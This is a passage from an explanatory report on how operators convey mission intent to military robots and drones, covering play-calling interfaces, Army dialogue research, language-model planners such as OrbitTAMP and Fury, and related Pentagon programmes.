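Operators conveyed intent to the OFFSET robots mostly through plays. "Area patrol", one of Northrop's examples, specifies how each robot should behave as part of a group, so the operator doesn't have to choose individual routes. It doesn't include the reason for the patrol. A play called "inspect bridge" would likewise omit the reason for the inspection, just as that task alone would in a written order, however well the aircraft's software coordinated with other robots.

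### Autonomy software bought separately from the aircraft

The US Air Force's Skyborg programme tried to create one autonomy system for several types of aircraft. Its software first flew on a Kratos Mako in April 2021, then on a larger General Atomics MQ-20 later that year. In the first flight, it followed navigation commands, stayed within the aircraft's performance limits and reacted to geofences, which are map boundaries that the aircraft must not cross. The software therefore received intent as commands and rules for carrying them out. This tested the basic functions that an adaptive aircraft needs, but left the question of how to convey a mission's purpose for later work.

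The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft meant to operate with crewed fighters, also keep mission and flight software separate. The mission autonomy software chooses what the aircraft does, while the aircraft's own flight software keeps it flying safely. In Taylor's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (2025), Colonel John Dayton calls this approach "mission autonomy sold separately". The government owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which specifies the interface between the two kinds of software.

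*Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (Defense One, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the Air Force had put software from RTX Collins on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and software from Shield AI on Anduril's YFQ-44. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, software from both RTX Collins and Shield AI has flown on both aircraft, and a YFQ-44A switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a flight. Five companies are competing to supply the software. The Air Force planned to choose it separately from the aircraft and to make its first production decision in 2026.

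These flights are good evidence that the interface works, but they provide less evidence of how much the aircraft can decide. In one YFQ-42A flight, a human on the ground sent commands directly to the aircraft, which executed them for more than four hours. The aircraft received intent as a series of commands, so someone had already turned the purpose into tasks. This can be sensible when the link works, but the flight did not test what the aircraft would do if the commands stopped.

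Interchangeable software also makes intent harder to preserve. Two products can accept the same command and respond differently to a lost link, with one flying home and the other continuing. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft switches software at 05:09. The new program has to receive the purpose, the airspace closure, the reserve and the approval to inspect the ford, and give each the same meaning as the old one did. Otherwise, the aircraft could reach the bridge under rules that nobody chose, out of range of anyone who could correct them. Preventing this requires the products to share a common representation of the mission, in addition to an interface between software and airframe.

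### What seven experts would do about a silent wingman

A Swedish-led study looked at intent from the pilot's perspective. If an uncrewed wingman loses contact with the pilot it works with, it could in principle predict what that pilot would want. The researchers tried to identify the information this would require.

The researchers reviewed eight documents on uncrewed aircraft and held one-hour interviews with four fighter pilots, one ground control operator and two specialists in uncrewed aircraft operations. The scenario was a reconnaissance flight around the year 2040, during a period between peace and war. Participants played the pilot, using paper sheets as the map. They first took control of an uncrewed wingman from a ground operator, as planned, and later lost contact with it unexpectedly.

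The researchers sorted the answers using work domain analysis, a method for mapping the purposes, limits and resources that shape people's choices. The table applies their six levels to the aircraft at the bridge.

| Level | What it contains | Example for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | The kind of situation it is | A reconnaissance flight that has gone out of contact |
| Effects | The goals to achieve or maintain | Find a crossing, keep people safe, protect information |
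| Values | Priorities, measures of performance and constraints | The 4 km reserve and the airspace closure |
| Generic | Plans, procedures and alternatives | Inspect the bridge, or the ford if the bridge is unusable |
| Implementation | Current activities | Turn towards the ford and photograph it |
| Physical | Equipment and surroundings | Camera, radio, bridge and river |

The seven experts broadly agreed about the planned handover, and all expected to follow flight plans and a standard procedure. If the link was lost, they would all have tried to restore contact first, but they disagreed about what to do if that failed. Three pilots and the ground operator would have continued as long as the wingman seemed to be following its search plan. The two specialists would have ended the mission and wanted the wingman to land, or crash in a controlled way, at a place chosen to protect people. The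 fourth pilot was most concerned about the information on board and was willing to lose the aircraft to protect it.

These answers fit three goals the researchers found at the "effects" level: achieving the mission, safety from accidents, and security against deliberate threats. Each group put a different goal first. Some pilots said the commander's intent should determine the balance between them. A wingman would therefore need to know the order of priority as well as the general goals, because the goals alone could lead it to predict any of the three responses.

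Seven interviews are enough to show that experts disagree and suggest why, but too few to establish how common each view is among pilots. Both specialists gave the same answer, which may reflect their profession or coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that people may act differently in a cockpit from how they say they would in an interview. The study also can't settle why the handover produced more agreement than the lost link, because the handover was both planned and covered by a standard procedure, while the lost link was a surprise. No wingman used the resulting models in flight, so their value for predicting a pilot's intent remains untested.

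The experts who would have continued the mission planned to track the wingman, probably on radar, and would have taken a departure from its plan as a sign that something was wrong. They might therefore mistake a sensible change of plan for a fault.

The convoy's operator faces the same problem without radar. The aircraft will be back in radio range at 05:14 if it flies home from the bridge, but it may be out of contact until 05:24 if it goes on to the ford. An operator who knows only the original plan could report it lost at 05:15, while one who knows that it may inspect the ford would wait another nine minutes.

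## Tasking military robots by menu and dialogue before language models

Few soldiers will ever write a formula in temporal logic or an order in battle management language, so they need a system that turns what they say or click into tasks that software can carry out. Holder wrote in 2017 that the ways of directing autonomous systems were either slow and labour-intensive or very limited in scope, which reduced human–robot teams to teams of humans operating robots. The record in disaster relief fits that description. *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (Bonial, Lukin and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 40 documented uses of robots in disasters, only two of which involved any autonomous navigation.

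Before large language models, designers mainly tried two ways of tasking military robots. The operator either chose from a menu of prepared behaviours or talked to the machine.

### Calling a play

The menu approach borrows the idea of a play from team sports. A coach can call a complicated manoeuvre in a word or two because the players have rehearsed it and can work out the details themselves. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five ways for a supervisor to delegate work to a machine. His group's Playbook prototypes, which were planning tools for uncrewed vehicles, covered two of them.

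| What the supervisor provides | Example for the aircraft | In the Playbook prototypes? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Find a crossing the convoy can use | No |
| A plan | Inspect the bridge, then fly home | Yes |
| Things to avoid | Stay out of the closed airspace | No |
| Things to include | Use this aircraft and take off at 05:00 | Yes |
| A policy for comparing outcomes | Keeping 4 km in reserve matters more than seeing the ford | No, but a separate system used policies to share out radio capacity |

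In one prototype for combat aircraft, the operator picked a type of mission and marked four points on a map. Planning software then filled in the remaining steps or reported that no workable plan existed, for example because the aircraft did not have enough fuel. Five selections could be enough for a complete plan, but an operator who wanted more control could specify individual steps.

Delegation works only if the operator and the software break a task down in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that it requires a shared hierarchy of tasks and subtasks. The hierarchy in Miller's prototypes contained only actions and left their goals implicit. Adding goals would have meant changing the hierarchy, while adding things to avoid would mostly have required a new part of the interface.

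In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (2005), participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They used plays, set each robot's waypoints by hand, or combined the two. The researchers took the results as initial evidence that delegation works.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a larger system, IMPACT, that let one operator direct air, ground and sea vehicles defending a base. When the operator asked for air surveillance of a building, one program recommended a vehicle, a second planned a route around no-fly zones, and a third warned the operator if the vehicle would be late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks*).

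In the laboratory's first IMPACT experiment, volunteers with experience of drones or base defence could call 13 plays for six simulated vehicles by mouse, touchscreen or voice. Six of the seven volunteers finished the 20-minute mission. They used the mouse far more than anything else. Two tried speech, and the one who tried touch never completed a play correctly that way. The speech recogniser got about 22 per cent of words wrong, even in sentences its grammar covered. But when plays were completed correctly, the mouse was on average only 2.5 seconds faster than speech. The experiment compared ways of calling a play, so it does not show how much the plays helped.

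Plays don't remove the operator's workload either. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) estimated the workload of a swarm commander in DARPA's OFFSET programme from five components, and the estimate often exceeded the overload threshold. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the researcher Julie Adams concludes from the same programme that one person can deploy such a swarm. Both findings can be true, but an overloaded commander has little attention left to notice that a play no longer serves its purpose.

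### The bridge inspection as a play

In a system like IMPACT, the flight to the bridge might have these settings:

| Setting | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Play | Inspect a point from the air | Operator |
| Place | Bridge1, at (0,12) | Operator, by clicking on the map |
| Aircraft | UAS1 | Software recommends, operator confirms |
| Report due | 06:00 | Operator |
| Route | 12 km each way | Software |
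| Minimum reserve | 4 km | Stored value, which the operator can change |
| Afterwards | Fly home | Part of the play |

At 05:12 the aircraft photographs the ruined bridge, completes the play and turns for home. It regains radio contact at 05:14. The operator has to look at the picture, realise the convoy still has no crossing, think of the ford, and call the same play again for Ford1.

The software rejects this second play because it would leave only 3.6 km in reserve. The operator can lower the minimum to 3 km, but the aircraft is still flying away from the ford, and after 26 seconds the inspection would leave less than even that. The software does the arithmetic well, but the operator has less than half a minute to make every judgement that depends on the purpose.

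*An Approach to Team Programming with Markup for Operator Interaction* (Brooks, de Visser and colleagues, 2013) describes a language for team plans that lets a designer prepare for this. The language is based on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. Several tokens can move at once, so a contingency plan can run beside the main plan and wait for its trigger. The designer can also set how long the operator has to choose an option before the software chooses one. For the aircraft, the trigger could be an unusable crossing, and the default option could be the nearest alternative. Beyond radio range, the waiting time would have to be zero. Brooks and colleagues had not yet evaluated the language when they wrote the paper.

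Miller's group also asked what happens to operators when no play fits. Operators used to good plays may become complacent or lose practice at controlling vehicles without them.

### Talking to a helicopter and a search robot

WITAS, a project at Linköping University in Sweden from the late 1990s, worked towards an autonomous helicopter that could watch road traffic. Oliver Lemon, Stanley Peters and colleagues at Stanford University built a dialogue system for it and tested it mostly with a simulated helicopter. An operator could say "fly to the hospital", or say "fly here" while clicking on a map. The software tracked current, planned and finished activities, so the operator could add a second job before the first was done. If a description fitted several objects, the system asked which one the operator meant.

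Its speech recogniser relied on a hand-written grammar, which worked well for the sentences it covered and failed on the rest. New users could not know which sentences it covered. The researchers therefore ran a second, less accurate recogniser alongside the first. When the grammar failed, the system used the second recogniser's guess to tell users what it had heard, what was wrong with it and which similar sentence would work. In a controlled experiment published in 2003, new users did better with these messages than without them.

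SUBTLE, a project that the US Army Research Office funded from 2007 at the University of Pennsylvania, Cornell and other universities, connected English to the controller synthesis described earlier. Its robots searched buildings, and the software handled an instruction in four steps:

1. A parser worked out the grammatical structure of the sentence.
2. The software matched the verb and its objects to an action the robot could perform.
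3. A template for that action produced formulas in temporal logic.
4. The synthesis algorithm generated a controller, or reported that none existed.

With suitable templates, the software would turn "if the bridge is out, go to the ford" into a formula like the one a specialist would write. It also recorded which sentence produced each formula. If someone told a robot to stay out of the kitchen and to visit a pantry behind it, the system could identify the two conflicting sentences. A soldier can correct sentences more easily than formulas.

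Every verb still needed a template, and every noun had to refer to a place on the map or something the sensors could detect. An engineer also had to define phrases such as "a crossing that the convoy can use".

### A robot with two hidden humans

Stanford's researchers had to guess which sentences people would use, but the US Army Research Laboratory set out to collect them. According to Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017), in *Applying the Wizard-of-Oz Technique to Multimodal Human-Robot Dialogue*, the laboratory wanted to let soldiers communicate with robots much as they do with one another. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants believe that a machine is autonomous while hidden people do some of its work.

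The participants, called commanders, directed a small four-wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building. They had to count doorways, shovels and shoes, and look for signs that someone had been there recently. They could say whatever they liked to the robot. They saw a map from its laser scanner, its text messages and the photographs they asked for, but no live video.

The laboratory automated the robot's side of the conversation in stages. In the first experiment, one hidden person typed the replies and passed simplified instructions to a second, who drove the robot with a joystick. In the second experiment, buttons replaced most of the typing. The third used a simulated copy of the building. In the fourth, software took over the conversation, while a human still drove the robot.

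*SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting corpus. It contains 278 dialogues of about 20 minutes each, with 93 commanders, and includes 89,056 utterances and 5,785 photographs. The software for the fourth experiment was trained on data from the first two. When tested on data from the third, it chose the correct response in 61 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the training method. More than half of its wrong responses would still have been appropriate. Annotators had transcribed the test dialogues by hand, so these scores probably don't reflect speech recognition errors.

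The speech recogniser got 25 per cent of words wrong with live users. Commanders in the fourth experiment used only 320 different words, compared with 661 to 738 in equally large samples from the earlier experiments. The software sent them more than twice as many words as the hidden humans had. Lukin and colleagues suspect that misunderstandings increased and that commanders fell back on simpler language. People were adapting to the machine, the opposite of what the laboratory wanted.

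### Where each part broke

ScoutBot was the laboratory's first automated system built from this material. In *ScoutBot*, Lukin, Gervits and colleagues (2018) trained the system on 1,500 pairs of instructions and responses, and it reached 86 per cent accuracy on instructions held back for testing. For each new instruction, it retrieved the most similar one from its training data and gave the paired response. This method coped well with hesitations such as "uh move um 10 feet".

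The table follows an instruction through the parts of such a system, with failures from the laboratory's experiments and prototypes.

| Part | Job | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns sound into words | "Turn right 45 degrees" became "turn right for you to grieve" |
| Interpretation | Finds the action and its details | Retrieval could confuse "go to the barrel, then take a picture" with the reverse order |
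| Grounding | Connects words to things on the map or in view | A commander said "the doorway" when the robot could see more than one |
| Clarification | Asks for missing information | ScoutBot could ask how far to move, but had no model of its surroundings to show that a doorway was ambiguous |
| Execution | Turns the result into movement | ScoutBot recognised "go to the orange cone" but could not drive there |

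The hidden humans were best at grounding. In one dialogue, a commander looking at an old photograph told the robot to continue down a hallway under an overhead light. The robot had since moved, and the light was out of view. After about 45 seconds, the hidden human replied that no light was visible and offered a new photograph. The commander accepted and gave a new instruction that referred to a red bucket instead. To repair the misunderstanding, the hidden human had to compare the instruction with both the old photograph and the current view. According to Bonial and colleagues, none of the laboratory's first three automated systems had the grounding or world model this requires.

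To improve interpretation, the laboratory developed Dialogue-AMR, a notation for the meaning of an utterance. It represents "turn", "rotate" and "pivot" as one robot action, and records whether that action lies in the past, present or future and whether the speech act is, for example, a command, a question or a promise. Specialists annotated 569 utterances, and their annotations of a sample agreed by 86.6 per cent. The notation is therefore consistent, but this agreement does not measure how well a robot acts on it. In 2024 the laboratory was still testing a robot that used the simpler notation on which Dialogue-AMR is based.

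### Why the purpose stayed with the human

The U.S. Army (2020) announced a resource that would let autonomous systems understand soldiers' "conveyed intent" in a mission. In the laboratory's dialogue research, "intent" usually refers much more narrowly to what a speaker is trying to do with one utterance. For example, "Take a picture" has the intent of a command, regardless of why the speaker wants the picture.

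If the operator said, "The convoy needs a crossing by 06:00," a human pilot would treat this as the reason for the whole flight. Dialogue-AMR would presumably class it as an assertion, which conveys information and requires no action. "Find the convoy a crossing" is a command, but the robot can follow it only if its repertoire includes a matching action. ScoutBot's repertoire consisted of fixed turns, movements of 1 to 10 feet and photographs.

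The experiments were also poorly suited to teaching a system about purpose. The commanders knew they were counting shoes, but the robot only had to move and take pictures, so most of the published examples are instructions such as "move forward five feet". The annotators grouped each instruction with the replies that completed it, but did not link these groups to the search they served. A system trained on this material could learn how people give instructions without stating their purpose.

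A few commanders went a little further and asked for photographs in all four directions after every movement. This request worked much like a standing rule, because the robot kept taking the photographs until they cancelled it. MultiBot, ScoutBot's successor, accepted instructions such as "scout Route Bravo ahead" for a team of air and ground robots, which is close to calling a play by voice. These systems dealt mainly with the first three of Holder's seven types, in which the human still specifies the task.

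### Buttons or speech

For a prepared task under time pressure, few interfaces work better than a menu, because it offers only what the software can do. Once the laboratory's hidden humans had buttons, commanders gave more instructions in the same 20 minutes, and more of those instructions succeeded. Speech becomes faster when the right button is several menus deep. In a flight demonstration with several aircraft over a city, operators reacted significantly faster when they called plays by voice.

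Menus are more reliable than speech in noisy conditions. At a word error rate of 25 per cent, an eight-word instruction would arrive intact only about one time in ten if the errors were independent. Many errors are harmless, but "ford" and "four" are easy to confuse. The commanders in the experiment were sitting at a desk, and speech recognition may be less accurate in the field. An operator may also be talking to someone else on the radio. The IMPACT volunteers who used speech called the play by voice and confirmed it with a mouse click, which is a sensible compromise. If the screen shows the planned route before that click, the operator also gets a short back brief.

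An operator can describe an unforeseen event in speech, whereas a menu may have no entry for it. But speech is more useful only if the software can act on what the operator says or ask a good question. For a flight beyond radio range, the aircraft has to ask early, and its most useful question before take-off would be what to do if the bridge is unusable. ScoutBot could ask for a missing distance because "move forward" is incomplete without one, but "inspect the bridge" is a complete instruction and would not have prompted the question about an unusable bridge.

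## Using language models to turn intent into tasks

A large language model learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to generate new text. It can process sentences that engineers did not anticipate, so an operator can type "the convoy needs a crossing by 06:00" without knowing which verbs the software covers. It also supplies general knowledge that engineers used to enter as rules. A model trained on text that mentions floods and lorries can connect "crossing" with a ford, and before take-off it can prompt the operator to specify what the aircraft should do if the bridge is unusable.

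This general knowledge may include the fact that many lorries can wade through 60 cm of water, but not how deep the ford is today or how much range the commander will risk. The model can write a fluent sentence about either without having that information.

A builder can give the model one of three jobs.

| The model's job | What it produces | Check before the aircraft acts | At 05:12, out of radio range |
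|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a specification | A form or a formula | Software checks it and the commander confirms it | The aircraft follows a plan computed on the ground |
| Draft courses of action | Several plans and a ranking | The commander chooses one | The aircraft follows the chosen plan and any branches in it |
| Direct the vehicle | Commands during the flight | Only the autopilot's limits and any guard | A model on board decides where to go next |

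### A form with blanks

Suppose the commander types: "A relief convoy leaves at 06:30 and has to get over the river. Tell its commander by 06:00 about a crossing that all its vehicles can use. Start with the bridge." A careful model would fill in a form like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The convoy commander knows of a crossing that every vehicle can use |
| Deadline | 06:00 |
| First task | Inspect Bridge1 |
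| If Bridge1 is unusable | *blank* |
| Minimum reserve | *blank* |
| Approval needed for new tasks | *blank* |

The airspace closure comes from stored data, so it does not depend on the model. Other software uses the blanks to determine which questions to ask the commander before 05:00. If the model instead guessed a reserve of 3 km, the form would look complete, and nobody would ask whether the commander wanted 4 km.

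Researchers at Stanford University have tested a form with blanks on spacecraft. Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, plan how one spacecraft approaches another, inspects it and leaves. Their system works in four stages:

1. A language model turns the command into a record with fields for priorities, hard limits, manoeuvres, durations, total time and waypoints. Priorities and limits have default values. The model must leave the other fields blank unless the command supports an entry.
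2. A planner lists the sequences of manoeuvres that a fixed graph allows and that agree with the record. The graph has 13 kinds of manoeuvre, which give 49,350 possible plans once the planner adds durations.
3. The planner estimates which plans will work, ranks them by the operator's priorities and uses the best one to fill in the missing manoeuvres and durations.
4. Other software proposes waypoints and computes a trajectory that obeys the laws of orbital motion and stays out of a safety zone around the target.

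No later stage may overwrite what the operator specified. In one example, the operator requests one orbit near the target and no more than five in total. The planner keeps both figures and chooses 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the departure.

The ranking treats small differences as ties, which makes it less rigid. For example, if two plans' safety margins differ by less than 5 metres, the plans are compared on the next priority. If the aircraft's reserve were a priority instead of a hard limit, a tolerance of half a kilometre would make reserves of 3.9 km and 4 km count as equal.

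An optimiser can reasonably choose the length of an approach, but it should not choose the aircraft's minimum reserve, because that depends on how much risk the commander accepts. Anyone who uses this design has to separate the blanks that software may fill from those that must go back to a person.

### Three hundred commands with known answers

Scoring a translation of intent is difficult when nobody knows exactly what the speaker meant. Takubo and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a mission record first and then using templates to turn it into an English command, so they knew the correct answer for every command. Neither step used a language model.

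They made three sets of 100 commands. They used the first to develop the model's instructions, then left those instructions unchanged. The second set had new missions in familiar wording, and the third had new missions in a terse radio style. The table shows the percentage of commands for which each method recovered the whole record exactly.

| Method | Development set | New missions, familiar wording | New missions, radio style |
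|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, a large commercial model | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small model | 75 | 78 | 70 |
| Ministral 3 8B, a small model | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| Hand-written rules | 92 | 92 | 57 |

The hand-written rules beat both small models until the wording changed, a weakness they shared with the dialogue systems of the early 2000s. A unit that can make its operators use a fixed phrasebook may therefore do better with rules than with a small model. The large model performed well on all three sets, but at 98 per cent accuracy, a unit that issued 20 such commands a day would still have one wrong record every two or three days.

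The form and the graph contributed a great deal to these results. When the same large model received only the command and the physical situation, it rarely produced a trajectory that matched the command. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model reached its output limit on 45, 44 and 69 commands in the three sets, which the researchers counted as failures. When the model also received the form and the graph but completed the whole plan in one step, it matched the command far more often. The staged planner still tended to find trajectories that better suited the operator's priorities.

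Automatic checking also helped a small model, Qwen. A program looked for entries that broke the format or contradicted the graph, and sent the errors back to the model for correction. Two rounds raised its score on the development set from 75 to 88 per cent. Allowing up to five rounds brought no further gain, because most of the remaining errors were valid records with the wrong meaning.

The hand-written rules had the same problem with the radio-style commands. A trajectory can be safe, efficient and physically possible but carry out the wrong mission. The system completed a trajectory in 85 per cent of cases, but only 60 per cent matched the intended mission.

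These are good results for a narrow task. All the commands stayed within the system's vocabulary, the spacecraft were simulated, and the operator described manoeuvres without having to explain their purpose. A similar test for the aircraft would include sentences such as "the convoy needs a crossing". The reference answers would be harder to write because two officers might disagree about whether that sentence permits a flight to the ford.

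### From English to temporal logic

The model can also write a formula for the synthesis tools described earlier. It can attempt any sentence, whereas the older SUBTLE robots needed a template for every verb.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the translation more reliable. NL2TL (2023) trains a model on pairs of sentences and formulas with the specific places and objects removed, so the model learns patterns it can reuse elsewhere, such as "visit A, then B". ConformalNL2LTL (2025) builds the formula in pieces and asks for help when the model's answers are too uncertain. The user chooses a success rate, and the method uses examples with known answers to decide when to ask. The guarantee of that rate depends on new commands resembling those examples. Takubo and colleagues cite a 2026 study that several of them co-wrote as an example of work that turns safety requirements in English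 into mathematical constraints.

Synthesis can catch some of the resulting mistakes. Suppose the commander says, "Don't come home until you've found a crossing the convoy can use." A literal translation is:

`¬h U usable_seen`

Here `usable_seen` means that the aircraft has seen a usable crossing. Like `¬h U b` earlier, the formula is false at take-off. Even if someone fixes that, the synthesis algorithm will reject the corrected formula, because both crossings may be unusable. A human pilot would have looked at both crossings and come back.

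Other mistakes pass the check. For "check the bridge or the ford, then come home", a model might write:

`◇((b ∨ f) ∧ ◇h)`

A controller for this formula exists, and the algorithm can prove it correct. The controller may send the aircraft to the ruined bridge and straight home, a 24 km round trip. The commander meant the aircraft to go on to the ford if the bridge was unusable, but "or" does not require that. A commander who can't read the formula could still spot the error if the software showed a sample flight for a morning when the bridge is down.

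### Drafting plans for a human to choose

A course of action is one candidate plan for achieving a mission. Staff officers normally prepare several and compare them, which takes time.

COA-GPT, which Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory presented in 2024, was an early attempt to draft military plans with a language model. The model received mission information as text and images, along with relevant military doctrine. It produced a plan within seconds and revised it when the commander commented. The researchers tested it in a military version of the computer game *StarCraft II* and reported better results than with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The game's scores measured the outcome of a battle and could not show whether a plan served a purpose that the commander had left partly unstated.

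A model might draft three options for the aircraft before take-off. In option A, the aircraft inspects the bridge and flies home. In option B, it also inspects the ford if the bridge is down, then flies directly home. Option C is the same as option B, except that the aircraft goes round the village on the way home.

If the model's input leaves out the airspace closure, the model will probably rank B first, because B inspects both crossings and leaves more range than C. A busy commander might accept that ranking. Ordinary software should therefore calculate the distances and remove unlawful options before anyone sees the list. The list would still lack the option of turning back to ask, and a commander who only picks from the list may never think of that option.

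The commander also has to choose before 05:10, when the aircraft leaves radio range. If the commander picks C, the aircraft has instructions for a destroyed bridge but not for a lorry stuck in the ford. Drafting therefore works better for a headquarters with hours to plan than for an aircraft that meets something unexpected.

Most of the recent official work in this area is for headquarters. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, provides planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools or vehicles so that it can plan and act as well as write. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), the company Scale AI describes agents that would run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions, though much of the description is in the future tense.

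The most striking figure for Thunderforge comes from a Breaking Defense article, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), according to which planning teams finished their analysis of a mission 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups. *Media Monitor* attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it. The same figure appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that promotes the company's e-book. The figure is hard to assess and best treated as a company claim until the tester publishes the number of teams, their tasks and how it judged quality. Faster analysis would be useful if the result holds up, but it would not show that the system understands a commander better.

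The Pentagon announced a broader project, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, it will connect the department's users with agents that help to analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. The department's AI office leads the project in partnership with three US commands. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the department promises options "within seconds", rigorous testing and human authority over targeting decisions. These promises describe what the system should do. Human authority will be mostly nominal unless people have enough time to examine the options they receive.

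### Letting the model direct the vehicles

At 05:12 a model aboard the aircraft could receive the picture of the ruined bridge, the commander's statement and the map, and output "inspect Ford1". If the ford were too deep, the model might suggest that the convoy cross on rafts. A BDI agent could suggest this only if it had a plan that mentioned rafts. The main attraction of the design is that it can suggest something nobody prepared, which also means that nobody could have tested that suggestion before the flight.

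The best-documented military example is a simulation from China. In *Tactical Decision for Multi–UGV Confrontation with a Vision–Language Model–Based Commander*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2025) put two teams of five ground vehicles in an arena of 30 by 16 metres. A vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, turned an overhead image into a written description of the vehicles, their surroundings and each region of the arena. A smaller language model used the description to give each vehicle a type of action and its next waypoint, and conventional software did the driving.

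The table shows how often each kind of commander won. The researchers ran ten experiments for each pairing.

| Commander | Wins against a rule-based opponent | Wins against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 58% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67% | 56% |
| One vision-language model for everything | 67% | 71% |
| Separate vision and planning models | 83% | 80% |

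Dividing the work between two models improved both the win rate and the speed, but with only ten experiments, the gains could be due largely to chance. The models' general knowledge was also not enough, and they still depended on the kind of hand-written rules they were supposed to replace. Without training on decisions from an expert system built on such rules, the same pair of models won only 67 and 71 per cent.

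The perception model's descriptions were often wrong. The researchers report that it had a hallucination rate of 21 to 24 per cent in the best system, meaning it described things that were not there. In the match they illustrate, most errors were about location, especially where vehicles stood close together, and two wrong positions directly affected the next orders. Each decision took about 15 seconds on average, long enough for a vehicle at full speed to cross the entire arena. The reconnaissance aircraft would cover only a quarter of a kilometre in that time, so the delay would matter much less for it.

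The designers of these vehicles had fixed the goal in advance. No human commander gave an intent, and the models received only the picture. The experiment therefore supports the claim that language models can plan for a team in a simple simulated contest, but it doesn't show whether they can work out what a particular commander wants.

Civilian drone developers are cautious about this design. Chen, Que and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, examined research papers and open-source projects and surveyed 52 developers in 15 countries. A language model controlled the aircraft directly in 5.4 per cent of the papers and 10.7 per cent of the projects. In the survey, which allowed more than one answer, 82.7 per cent of the developers favoured an onboard model that assists the flight software, and 26.9 per cent favoured direct control.

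Only 21 of the 52 respondents had started a project with a language model, and four of those had fully deployed it. The most common reason for not starting was that existing methods already met the need. The sample is small and self-selected, so the percentages are rough, but the evidence is independent because Chen and colleagues were not selling one of the systems.

### Fury and the hundred-million-dollar contest

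Scout AI, a Californian defence company founded in 2024, makes the opposite case with a product called Fury. In February 2026 it released a film of Fury coordinating a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Scout AI (2026) describes the process as follows:

1. The commander enters the intent for the mission.
2. Fury writes a plan and submits it for approval.
3. It gives each vehicle its task in ordinary language.
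4. It translates the tasks into the commands that each type of vehicle accepts, using the manufacturer's documentation.
5. It follows the vehicles' reports and video, and changes the plan as events require.

*AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* (Jacobs) describes a design with two levels of language model. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) plans the mission. Models with about 10 billion parameters aboard the vehicles carry out their parts of the plan and send commands to the driving and flight software. If a vehicle loses its link to the large model, it still has a small one on board.

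The demonstration was an attack on an empty truck, and accounts of human control over it differ. Scout AI says that an operator stayed "in the loop for supervision", while Jacobs reports that the final sequence ran without human intervention in real time. Both can be true if the operator approved the plan and then watched. "In the loop" can mean approving a plan or approving each action, which are very different arrangements for someone deciding how much to delegate.

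New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an order that Fury could work out for itself, but this is still a task rather than a commander's intent. A film from Fury's developer is evidence that the parts can work together on real vehicles, but a single film can't show how often they fail. The developer expected to need at least another year before Fury was ready to deploy.

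In January 2026 the Pentagon opened the $100 million Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest for software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control* reports that entries must take a commander's intent through voice, text and touch and turn it into machine action. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) wants commanders to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

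That list overlaps with the slots Klein found in officers' statements of intent, but it omits purpose. The instruction "Photograph the bridge by 05:30, stay out of the closed airspace, and put safety before speed" specifies an effect, a constraint, a time and a priority, but without a purpose, it gives an agent no reason to continue to the ford. Contestants could meet the stated requirement very well and still build only a better way of giving tasks.

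On 19 November 2026 the department said the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results after the contest ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement contained no scores, so until the results appear, nobody outside the contest can compare the entries with one another or with an older system such as IMPACT.

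### Should commanders treat agents as subordinates?

In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) argues that the US military should stop treating agents as tools. He would place them under human commanders, qualify them on real missions, run them on models that units control, and leave the risk with humans. Commanders would learn to trust an agent by watching how it performs when cut off from them. Nichols accepts that an agent can't answer for its actions as a human subordinate can, so all responsibility stays with the commander.

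His main evidence that agents can receive intent is his hobby. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents on computers in his basement to look for underpriced hardware to buy. This is useful experience of writing and revising instructions, but a bad purchase costs him money and he can return to the computer whenever he likes, whereas an aircraft at a ruined bridge has 28 km of range left and no contact with anyone.

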